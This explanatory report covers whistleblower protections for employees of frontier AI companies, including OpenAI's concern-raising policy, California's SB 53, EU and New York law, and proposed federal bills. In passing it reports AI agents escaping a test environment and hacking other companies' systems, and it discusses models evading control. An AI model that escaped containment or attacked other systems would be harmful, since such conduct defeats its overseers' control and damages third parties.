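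AIWI reviewed the 2024 policy with a group of whistleblowing scholars and lawyers, and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the new version at least partly meets eight of them, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical: a central role for Compliance, a separate category for AI safety concerns, and deadlines for replying to people who report concerns. AIWI called the new version the most comprehensive policy published by any frontier AI company. OpenAI told AIWI that it had already begun revising the policy before receiving the recommendations, so it is unclear how many of the changes resulted from them.

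The separate category for safety concerns clarified the old policy's confusing scope, which is why AIWI welcomed it, but it also introduced a distinction between investigations and reviews. Employees now have a better idea of where to report a skipped test, but less assurance that anyone will formally establish what happened.

AIWI's first remaining criticism is that OpenAI has not shown how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives. If Compliance officers depend on the people they may have to investigate for their jobs, sending a report to them instead of to the lawyers may change little.

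The process also has no appeals step. If Compliance decides that the right people approved the launch without the test, the engineer has no stated right to take her concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee herself. OpenAI's process for model misbehaviour is better on this point. Fried and Sabin reported that an employee who loses an argument about disclosing an incident can go to senior leadership. OpenAI could offer a similar appeal to people who report skipped tests.

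Perhaps the most serious criticism is that an at-will employee may be unable to enforce OpenAI's no-retaliation promise in court. AIWI also points out that OpenAI could claim lawyer-client confidentiality over discussions of her report to keep useful evidence out of a lawsuit. The policy excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. That is sensible, since reporting a concern shouldn't protect poor work, but if the engineer gets a bad review a month later, OpenAI will be the first to judge whether the review was honest.

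AIWI therefore advises people at any frontier company to consult an independent lawyer before making a high-stakes internal report. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, AIWI's founder, Koch (2026), argued that the October dismissals exposed the risks of letting AI companies do so. AIWI campaigns for stronger protection, so this is an advocate's reading of a disputed case. But OpenAI had published a promise not to retaliate two years before the dismissals, and outsiders still could not check whether the company had kept it.

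AIWI's last main criticism is that OpenAI doesn't describe any monitoring of how well its system works. AIWI also could not find commitments to some steps that California law requires, such as monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. OpenAI may be taking these steps without mentioning them in the policy. AIWI cautions against concluding that OpenAI's system is worse than its competitors', because OpenAI has published more for critics to examine.

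### How often employees use the channels

No frontier AI company regularly publishes how many reports it receives, how many it upholds or what happens to the people who make them. All nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index scored zero for measuring whether their reporting systems work. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its policy through internal and external reviews, and AIWI notes that the company informally gave METR some information about the channel's use during a review of its safety framework. Publishing regular statistics would be more useful. Slightly more than half of 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study did so.

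In July 2025, AIWI began a campaign, with more than 35 signatories, asking AI companies to publish first their policies for handling internal complaints and then the results. Publishing the policies should be easy, because describing who receives a complaint reveals nothing about how to build a model. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

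The little evidence from staff suggests that some would stop before choosing where to report a concern. One insider told AIWI that they knew little about their company's procedures and that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken whistleblowing training. If that is accurate, even learning how to report a skipped test could attract a manager's attention.

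The outcome of a concern raised internally usually becomes public only when the case reaches a court or the press. In Britain, a senior Google sales employee reported a manager who had shown clients a nude photograph of his wife. Google later fired the manager for gross misconduct. The employee also lost her job, in what Google called a normal restructuring, and a tribunal rejected her claim of retaliation. The case suggests that an internal report at a large AI developer can have consequences, though the misconduct had nothing to do with AI and was much easier to recognise than a badly designed safety test.

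In the closest example involving AI safety, two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's policy lists weak monitoring as an example of a safety concern. If the two had gone to Compliance after the executives answered them, Compliance could have closed the review on the grounds that the right decision makers already had the information.

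## Which disclosures does the law protect?

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts. Many of the dangers that worry AI employees are legal, so these laws would not much help an employee who takes her concern further after her company has dismissed it.

Suppose an engineer at Calder, the imaginary company, believes a system for testing models is poorly isolated from the internet. A model that is good at hacking might escape and break into other companies' computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Nothing has gone wrong yet. She tells her manager, who says the test has to go ahead. She then tells a government authority, and finally a journalist. Whether Calder may punish her for any of these disclosures depends on where she works, what her job is and how bad she thinks an escape would be.

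### Why ordinary law fits badly

A protected disclosure is one for which the law bars retaliation against the reporter, depending on what is reported, who receives it and whether the reporter reasonably believes it. No single US law defines which disclosures qualify. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of crimes and of a "substantial and specific danger", but only those made by government employees. Private-sector employees rely on separate statutes for particular kinds of wrongdoing. Whistleblower Network News' *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill* points out that such statutes cover nuclear and airline workers but not AI workers.

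California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who tell a manager or a government agency about something they reasonably believe is illegal. But until 2026 California had no law on how AI developers should manage catastrophic risks, so the Calder engineer could have been right about the danger and still had no protection.

One reason to tie protection to illegality is that a court can usually decide whether an employee had grounds to think someone broke a rule, whereas a claim of danger may force it to choose between experts. Another is that an employee who lost an argument about a lawful decision could otherwise gain protection by calling it dangerous. Both reasons are stronger in an old industry, where lawmakers have had decades to ban the worst practices, than in one where the rules are a year old.

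Three places where AI companies employ people now have something broader, or at least more specific:

| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive | New York Labor Law, section 740 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current, former and prospective workers, contractors, shareholders and others, plus colleagues or relatives who might suffer for the report | Current and former employees, and individual contractors |
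| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of EU law in the areas covered, including the AI Act | A breach of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem | An internal channel or an authority; the public under certain conditions | A supervisor or a public body |
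| Standard of belief | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable grounds to believe the information was true | Reasonable belief |
| Remedies | Damages, court orders and legal fees | Set by each country, but including interim relief and full compensation | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and sometimes punitive damages |

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, identifies only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have done so by January 2026. Other developers have probably passed the threshold since, but an employee may have to know the size of her company's training runs to know whether the law protects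 her.

The law's main innovation is to protect some reports of danger even if nobody has broken a rule. This protection applies only to a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a model causing injury after its developer loses control of it, and theft of a model's weights that leads to harm. LawAI thinks the definition could be read broadly enough to include everyone who works on information security, or so narrowly that it includes only part of the safety team. If the Calder engineer maintains the company's network, she may not find out whether she is covered until a court decides her case.

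The danger must also result from a "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. If a criminal directed each step of a model's cyberattack on a hospital, the attack would probably not count, even if more than 50 patients died.

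An escape from Calder's test system could be both a cyberattack and a loss of control, so the engineer's difficulty is judging whether the harm would be large enough. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance of a break-in costing $20 million and a 1% chance of one costing $2 billion. The first is 50 times too small to qualify. The second is large enough, but SB 53 does not define how probable a risk must be to count as "material". An engineer who had predicted exactly what happened at Hugging Face might have had the same difficulty. LawAI fears that people will stay silent because they can't do this calculation, and notes that no earlier state law had such a threshold.

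Employees get wider protection when they report a breach of SB 53 itself. The law requires a large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that breaks its own framework breaks the law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports that, whatever her job. If Calder promises in its framework to keep test systems off the internet, the engineer can report a breach without predicting a catastrophe. If Calder promises only "appropriate" safeguards, she will struggle to identify a breach. Because Calder writes the framework, it has some control over which of its employees' reports the law protects.

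SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer is following its framework. LawAI observes that this lets employees correct such statements with legal protection for the first time, but only through the authorities. Calder's tester could therefore tell the attorney general that the announcement "passed our safety tests" was misleading. The ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so Calder might defend itself by showing that the questions it dropped really were bad. But the tester needs only reasonable cause for her belief, so she could keep her protection even if she were wrong about the announcement.

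### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. Every month, the developer must update the person who made the report on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. This prevents a manager from hiding an engineer's concern from the directors, but it doesn't require the directors to act on it.

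LawAI points out that an employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but is protected from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" for that belief. An engineer with a sincere hunch can therefore report it, but has no claim under SB 53 if Calder identifies her and fires her for it.

AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy lets all employees use its anonymous channel for concerns under the law, and takes this as a sign that the company may regard all of them as covered by the law. Even if it does, opening the channel to all employees doesn't give them all a right to sue.

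If Calder retaliates, the engineer can ask a court to stop it before her case ends. In deciding whether to grant a temporary order, the judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order, which could keep her in her job while her colleagues watch what happens to her. SB 53 also adopts the contributing-factor test for proving retaliation.

The penalties for retaliation are much weaker. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but LawAI puts the state's fine for retaliating against a whistleblower at no more than $10,000. That is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. It could cost Calder far more if the engineer sued, but only if she is willing to do so.

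### The dispute over the late amendments

Earlier versions of SB 53 protected more workers than the final law does. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed a version that protected employees in general when they reported a "critical risk" or misstatements about how a developer was managing one. The committee argued that the need to protect experts who warned about AI models was "clear" because the models were complex and opaque and regulators oversaw them very little. An analysis of another version for the California Legislature described protections that also covered contractors. The final law leaves contractors out, although AI companies often use them to attack the companies' own models in search of weaknesses.

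Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* welcomes the secure channel and the duty to tell employees about their rights. However, it argues that the limits on who can report and on how much harm they must foresee may deter people with reasonable concerns.

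The one advantage LawAI sees in the narrower version is that the people responsible for safety incidents are likely to make better-informed reports. This is true of a disputed biology test, but less so of the Calder engineer's problem. Someone who configures networks may be the first to notice that a test system can reach the internet when the safety team may have assumed it couldn't. Still, "illusion" is too strong a word, because any employee can report a breach of a framework or a misleading safety claim, and before 2026 no California law written for AI made either illegal.

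### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires every member state to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain areas. Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that Act, and under the Act's timetable this took effect on 2 August 2026. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models had begun a year earlier. During that year, an employee who reported a breach of those duties could be sure of protection only if the breach also fell within an area the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

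The directive covers far more people than SB 53, including contractors, volunteers, shareholders and job applicants. It also protects colleagues who help a whistleblower and relatives who might face retaliation at work. LawAI considers protection for relatives important in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

The directive, however, protects a narrower range of disclosures than New York's law because they must concern a breach. It also covers conduct that technically obeys a rule but defeats its purpose, and breaches that are very likely to happen. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to keep the models adequately secure. If the engineer worked in Dublin, she could argue that poor isolation broke those duties. Calder might reply that the Act exempts research and testing before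 a model goes on the market. Her case would be stronger if Calder were retesting a model already on sale.

She would be wise to use Calder's formal channel as well as telling her manager, because the directive protects reports made through internal channels and an informal conversation may not qualify. She could also report directly to an authority. For general-purpose models, the authorities include the European Commission's AI Office, which opened an online whistleblowing tool in November 2025.

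The directive also protects her when she talks to the journalist if she has gone to an authority and it has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She can go public sooner if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent or obvious danger, or that going to the authority would expose her to retaliation or achieve little. A court may later decide whether her reasons were good enough, but she doesn't have to prove that the authority was wrong.

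### New York

New York's older law was not written for AI, but in some ways it fits the engineer's problem better than SB 53 does. Since January 2022, section 740 has protected current and former employees and individual contractors who report an activity they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It sets no minimum number of deaths, and LawAI says significant harm to even one person can be enough.

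The danger must still be to health or safety. If the engineer feared that an escaped model would shut down a hospital's computers, she would have a good case. If she feared only that it would steal another company's data, as happened at Hugging Face, Calder could argue that nobody's health or safety was at stake. She could then try to show that Calder was breaking a law, such as the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI once it is in force.

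New York generally expects employees to make a good-faith effort to notify their employer before going to a public body. The engineer has done that by telling her manager. She could skip this step if the danger were imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believed that her supervisor already knew and wouldn't fix the problem. A public body can be a regulator, the police, a court or a legislature, but not a newspaper.

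Threatening to report an employee to the immigration authorities also counts as retaliation under the law. That would help a visa holder whose manager made such a threat, but it wouldn't extend her visa if she lost her job.

### Digital Realty and the risk of telling only the company

Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law. The company dismissed him. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which gives securities whistleblowers double back pay and lets them go straight to court. But he had never reported his suspicions to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him. The Act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, and the justices held that its ban on retaliation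 protects only people who meet that definition.

The law still protects some internal reports after the ruling. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud to a supervisor, but they have only 180 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department, and Somers had not filed one. Even so, the case shows how a legal definition can penalise employees for first raising a problem internally, as most companies ask.

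Securities law matters more to AI employees than it did a year ago. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Its staff can now claim Sarbanes-Oxley protection if they reasonably believe that a false safety claim is defrauding shareholders. The Calder engineer would need to show a similar belief. Telling investors that a badly isolated test system is secure might be fraud, but the poor isolation alone is not.

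AIWI cites research finding that people who reported internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. A law protecting only outside reports would therefore not cover most of the people who end up in court. The figure doesn't mean that going to a regulator is safer. Most employees try their managers first, so internal reporters would make up most of the cases even if both routes were equally risky.

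### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would avoid that mistake. It protects reports to a supervisor, to a colleague with power to act, to a regulator or law enforcement agency, and to any member of Congress. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe that they are reporting one of three things:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
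- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI.

An employee who suffered retaliation would file a complaint with the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation including her legal fees. An engineer who earned $400,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months would receive $1.2 million in back pay. No contract could waive these rights or require arbitration first.

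LawAI particularly welcomes the bill's protection for reports of danger, because it fills the gap left by laws about illegal acts. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object to the bill's wording about failing to respond appropriately, which they call unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. The engineer would have to show that the danger existed and that Calder had handled it badly, or at least that she reasonably believed both. When she first tells her manager, Calder has not yet had a chance to respond. If Calder then held one meeting about the test system, it could claim to have responded appropriately.

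She might avoid the problem by using the third category, under which the bill protects reports of security lapses regardless of how the company responded. A test system that lets a model reach the internet may also be open to thieves. An employee who feared that a model would give bad advice about a virus would not have this option.

Gitau and colleagues, who work with AIWI, want the bill enacted. They also want it to cover breaches of state AI laws, since a report that Calder had violated SB 53 would not count as a report of a federal violation. Another gap is that the bill may not protect people who work for third-party evaluators. If METR tests Calder's model under a partnership and one of its staff sees that Calder has reported only the good results, the bill may not stop Calder from retaliating against her, because Calder is not her employer. More people could soon be in that position.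 *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

The bill has no fine for retaliation. Gitau and colleagues suggest a fine of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, which would be at most $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. They also want clear compensation for lost equity, which may be worth more to an AI engineer than double her salary.

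Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. In April 2026, the unofficial tracker congress.wiki still listed no progress since that day. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They say the amendment adds contractors, but the original bill already covers independent contractors. The amendment will become law only if the final defence act includes it.

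### The broader AI bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would protect employees from retaliation, and *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes it as making leading state laws on retaliation national standards. Sayidali and colleagues report that it protects both internal and external reports, though they consider Grassley's bill stronger.

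In exchange, the draft would have blocked state laws regulating the development of AI models for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. An engineer in Texas would gain from this, while one in California might gain or lose, depending on how closely the federal version followed SB 53.

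In July, the same two representatives turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, calls the whistleblower title the June draft's "best-thought-out provision" because it covered the whole industry and had no expiry date. It criticises the new bill's treatment of whistleblowers. The July bill would also have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, so employees could have reported breaches of fewer state rules even if SB 53's ban on retaliation had survived. Trahan revised the bill in November to let states keep stronger laws, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

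Hashim and colleagues compared that revised bill with two newer ones in Transformer's issue of 4 December. One is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have published as a discussion draft. The other is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, whose announcement Targeted News Service carried on 3 December. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The comparison covers licensing, testing and liability but does not mention protection for employees. Nor does the press release from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and transparency. A press release or news summary can easily omit a clause on retaliation, so this is only weak evidence that the bills lack one.

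These bills could still help the engineer indirectly. If the SAFE AI Act made isolation of test systems a binding federal standard, poor isolation would become illegal, and section 1102.5 would protect a California employee who reported it. The Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. A covered employee in California who spoke to one of them could probably claim SB 53's protection for telling a federal authority, which she can't do when she speaks to METR. But most of the Act's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

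Separate Senate talks between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had produced no public text by mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with a 56–44 majority in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and President Trump could veto any bill that Congress passes. Grassley's bill has had Republican sponsors from the start, so it may have better prospects than the more ambitious ones.

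### Where the engineer's protection starts and stops

The table assumes that the engineer's belief is reasonable and that Calder is large enough for each law to apply.

| Law or proposal | She tells her manager | She tells an authority | She tells a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law, before SB 53 | Only if poor isolation is illegal | Only if poor isolation is illegal | No |
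| SB 53, if she is a covered employee | Yes, if an escape could be catastrophic or Calder has broken the Act | Yes, on the same conditions | No |
| SB 53, if she is not | Only if Calder has broken the Act or another law | Only if Calder has broken the Act or another law | No |
| EU directive | Yes, for a breach of the AI Act, most safely through the formal channel | Yes, for a breach, even if she has not told Calder | Only if the authority fails to act in time or another exception applies |
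| New York | Yes, if the danger is to public health or safety or Calder is breaking a law | Yes, usually after she has told Calder | No |
| Dodd-Frank, after *Digital Realty* | No | Only the SEC, about a breach of securities law | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act and defence amendment (proposed) | Probably, but Calder may claim that it responded appropriately | Probably, including any member of Congress | No |
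| Great American AI Act (draft) | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR (proposed) | Sponsors have announced no new right | Sponsors have announced no new right | Sponsors have announced no new right |

The order of her disclosures matters too. Calder still may not punish her for what she told the authority, even if she also talks to the journalist. But the newspaper article gives Calder a lawful reason to dismiss her, and a court would then have to decide how far each disclosure motivated the dismissal.

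### Trade secrets

AI companies have a serious objection to broader protection, because disclosures can reveal sensitive information. To show that the test system is poorly isolated, the engineer may have to describe Calder's network, the model's hacking abilities and perhaps an unfixed flaw. If thousands of employees could disclose such things whenever they were sincerely worried, some would misjudge the danger. Calder might respond by telling fewer employees about its tests, leaving fewer people able to notice a problem.

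Supporters of broader protection can reply that the law could cover more people and more kinds of danger while still limiting who can receive a protected report. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press. It exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, and officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before passing a report to other parts of government. Grassley's bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement and Congress, though not to newspapers. But not all of the 535 voting members of Congress have offices equipped to protect the design of a frontier model. A bill that directed technical secrets to one secure office would answer the objection better.

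The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a person reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer without liability under trade-secret law. But the person must do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so the Act may not protect the engineer if what Calder is doing is dangerous but legal.

Protecting only reports made to authorities works only if those authorities can act on them, and LawAI doubts that California's can. The attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when a developer creates a catastrophic risk without breaking the law, the state's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and no federal agency has established jurisdiction over such risks. The engineer could therefore make a fully protected report to an official who believes her but can't order Calder to disconnect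 the test system.

Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure as a last resort, when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Companies can fairly ask who decides that a report has failed, which was also the weak point in the *Right to Warn* letter. The EU's three-month deadline is a partial answer, because both the employee and the company can tell when it has passed. But if Calder plans to run the test next week, the deadline would come too late, and the engineer would have to rely on the exception for imminent danger and hope that a judge later agreed with her.

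## What do other industries show about protecting people who report?

Protecting people who report problems can make workplaces safer, but only if employers face consequences for ignoring the protection. The best evidence comes from fraud and ordinary workplace accidents, where researchers can compare thousands of cases. Aviation and nuclear power offer less data, but they have decades of experience handling warnings about rare disasters, which are closer to what employees of AI companies worry about.

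### Who uncovers fraud

The most cited study of who exposes fraud is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009). They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 and narrowed them to 216 by excluding small and foreign companies, dismissed cases and cases settled for little money. For each of the 216, they read about 800 news articles to find out who first exposed the fraud. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's directors and managers. The well-known 17% figure for employees is their share of those 152 cases.

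That 17% is only about 26 cases, and the researchers sometimes found it hard to decide who should get credit for exposing a fraud. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive whom the press called the whistleblower, because the scandal was already emerging when her warning became public. Reporters may also have had secret tips from employees, so 17% could be too low. The figure also doesn't show how often employees who know about a fraud report it, since the sample leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and those that companies stopped early.

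Congress gave corporate whistleblowers new protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but Dyck and colleagues found no sign that this affected how often employees exposed fraud. The share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, after new standards gave them more responsibility for detecting it. This is weak evidence that the protection failed, because the study had so few employee cases and only about two years of data after the Act. But it is a reason not to assume that a new right to sue will quickly produce more reports.

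### When losing a job costs less

To test whether fear of dismissal keeps people quiet, researchers need something that changes how painful it is to lose a job without changing how employers behave. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases in US unemployment benefits, which make dismissal less painful for everyone, including people fired for complaining.

After the increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, and the regulator found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated in companies with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation was more likely. This is good evidence that the increases caused the rise in complaints. An earlier abstract of the study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law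 which completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. That estimate is less certain because it extrapolates from partial protection to complete protection, which no law has provided.

More complaints are useful only if they lead to less harm. In *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) measured harm directly, using injury rates. They studied an exception to at-will employment that state courts created for dismissals that violate public policy. It came to cover people fired for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. Only California had the exception in 1970, but 15 states had it by 1980 and 42 by 1990, so the researchers could compare changes in injury rates in states that had just adopted it with changes in states that hadn't.

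Adopting the exception reduced workplace injuries and illnesses by 11–13%, starting the following year. The national fatal injury rate fell 41% between 1980 and 1994, and Johnson and colleagues attribute about a seventh of that decline to the exception. It's impossible to say how much of the benefit came from whistleblowers, because the exception also protected injured workers who claimed compensation, and those claims raise an employer's insurance premiums.

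The exception let employees sue for punitive damages, which could be very large. Protections that state legislatures passed had a smaller and less certain effect on average, and helped most where the penalties were heavy. The main federal workplace safety law also bans retaliation, but sets no fine for employers who retaliate. The link between heavier penalties and better protection is a concern for California, because its fine for retaliation under SB 53 is so small.

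The exception also worked better where workers had a union, which could explain their rights and help them make a claim. Most staff at AI companies have no union.

### Paying people to report

Another approach is to pay people who report. Under the False Claims Act, someone who learns that a company has defrauded the US government can sue on the government's behalf. The lawsuit stays secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. If the case succeeds, the person who brought it receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered.

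Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. The government pays many of the bills in healthcare, and rewards for reporting fraud are common there. Healthcare also had a smaller proportion of frivolous lawsuits. The gap in employee reporting remained after the researchers controlled for how heavily an industry was regulated and how many layers of management it had, but healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the gap.

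*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides a stronger test, using more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012. During that period, three appeals courts issued rulings that raised the likely rewards for whistleblowers in their regions. In 2002, for example, one decided that a whistleblower could recover more than the amount alleged in the original complaint. Judges had no reason to time these rulings to suit whistleblowers, so comparing the affected courts with the others before and after each ruling comes close to an experiment.

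Lawsuits in the affected courts rose by 6.9%. The Justice Department's investigations lasted 36.5% longer, and slightly more cases ended in government intervention or a settlement. This suggests that the extra lawsuits were not mostly opportunistic, since the department should have dropped such cases quickly. The proportion of people who had told the company before suing did not fall, although critics of rewards had predicted that it would.

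That last result covers only people who eventually sued. The lawsuits won't show whether a larger reward persuaded someone to say nothing until a problem had grown, or whether the company would have fixed the problem after an early complaint. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes research by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan arguing that oversized payouts can delay repairs by discouraging employees from talking to their managers.

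Dey and colleagues also tracked what happened to the whistleblowers. According to the employees' lawsuits, their companies fired more than a third of them and harassed about 16%, and only 21% of cases involved no retaliation. Companies mostly ignored the original complaint and opened an internal investigation in just 6% of cases. But among 89 people whose careers the researchers could trace online, about half found a new job at least as good as the old one, usually within about a year.

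Ten years later, the whistleblowers' annual income was still about $5,500 to $6,500 lower than that of similar colleagues. The researchers inferred income from the neighbourhood where each person lived, which is a crude measure. They estimated the expected reward at about $140,000, enough to cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 21 years. But that figure is an average, and most whistleblowers get nothing, since fewer than 30% of the lawsuits reached a settlement. Someone deciding whether to report can't know whether they will receive a reward.

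Rewards from the SEC are uncertain too. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) states that the agency pays 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and only if a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Office of the Whistleblower Awards Over $60 Million to Whistleblowers* reports that 48 people shared just over $60 million that year, down from more than $255 million shared by 47 people the year before. The average award fell from about $5.4 million to $1.3 million.

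### Do companies with more reports behave better?

A rise in internal reports can mean either more misconduct or less fear of reporting. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, examined nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The data came from NAVEX, which also supplies Anthropic's reporting platform.

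The researchers reported figures from an earlier version of the study in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). A company that used its internal reporting system one standard deviation more, roughly the gap between a typical company and a fairly heavy user, had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

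These are correlations, so a company couldn't expect to cut its legal bills by a fifth just by advertising its hotline. A well-run company may encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for unrelated reasons, and Stubben and Welch found in the earlier version that companies with weaker governance used their reporting systems less. The result is still a reason not to find a low number of reports reassuring. It provides little evidence about technical dangers, though, because 54.9% of the reports concerned matters such as harassment and discrimination, and only 8.1% concerned workplace safety.

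Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, compared 317 large companies whose employees had complained to the Labor Department of retaliation between 2003 and 2010 with matched companies that had no known complaint. The companies with complaints misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively for at least two years after the complaint.

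Wilde thinks managers behave better because they expect regulators to be watching. Auditors may be watching too, since Lee and Qin found that companies facing such allegations paid significantly higher audit fees, whether or not the allegations had substance. But some of these companies would have improved anyway, because employees tend to complain when a company is at its worst. Matching reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* points out that the sample also leaves out every whistleblower who did not file a retaliation complaint.

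*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) found heavier fines and longer prison sentences in cases that involved a whistleblower. Here too, the cause is uncertain. The whistleblower's evidence may have led to the harsher penalties, or the worst frauds may have been the most likely to prompt someone to report.

### How aviation separates the collector from the regulator

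In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

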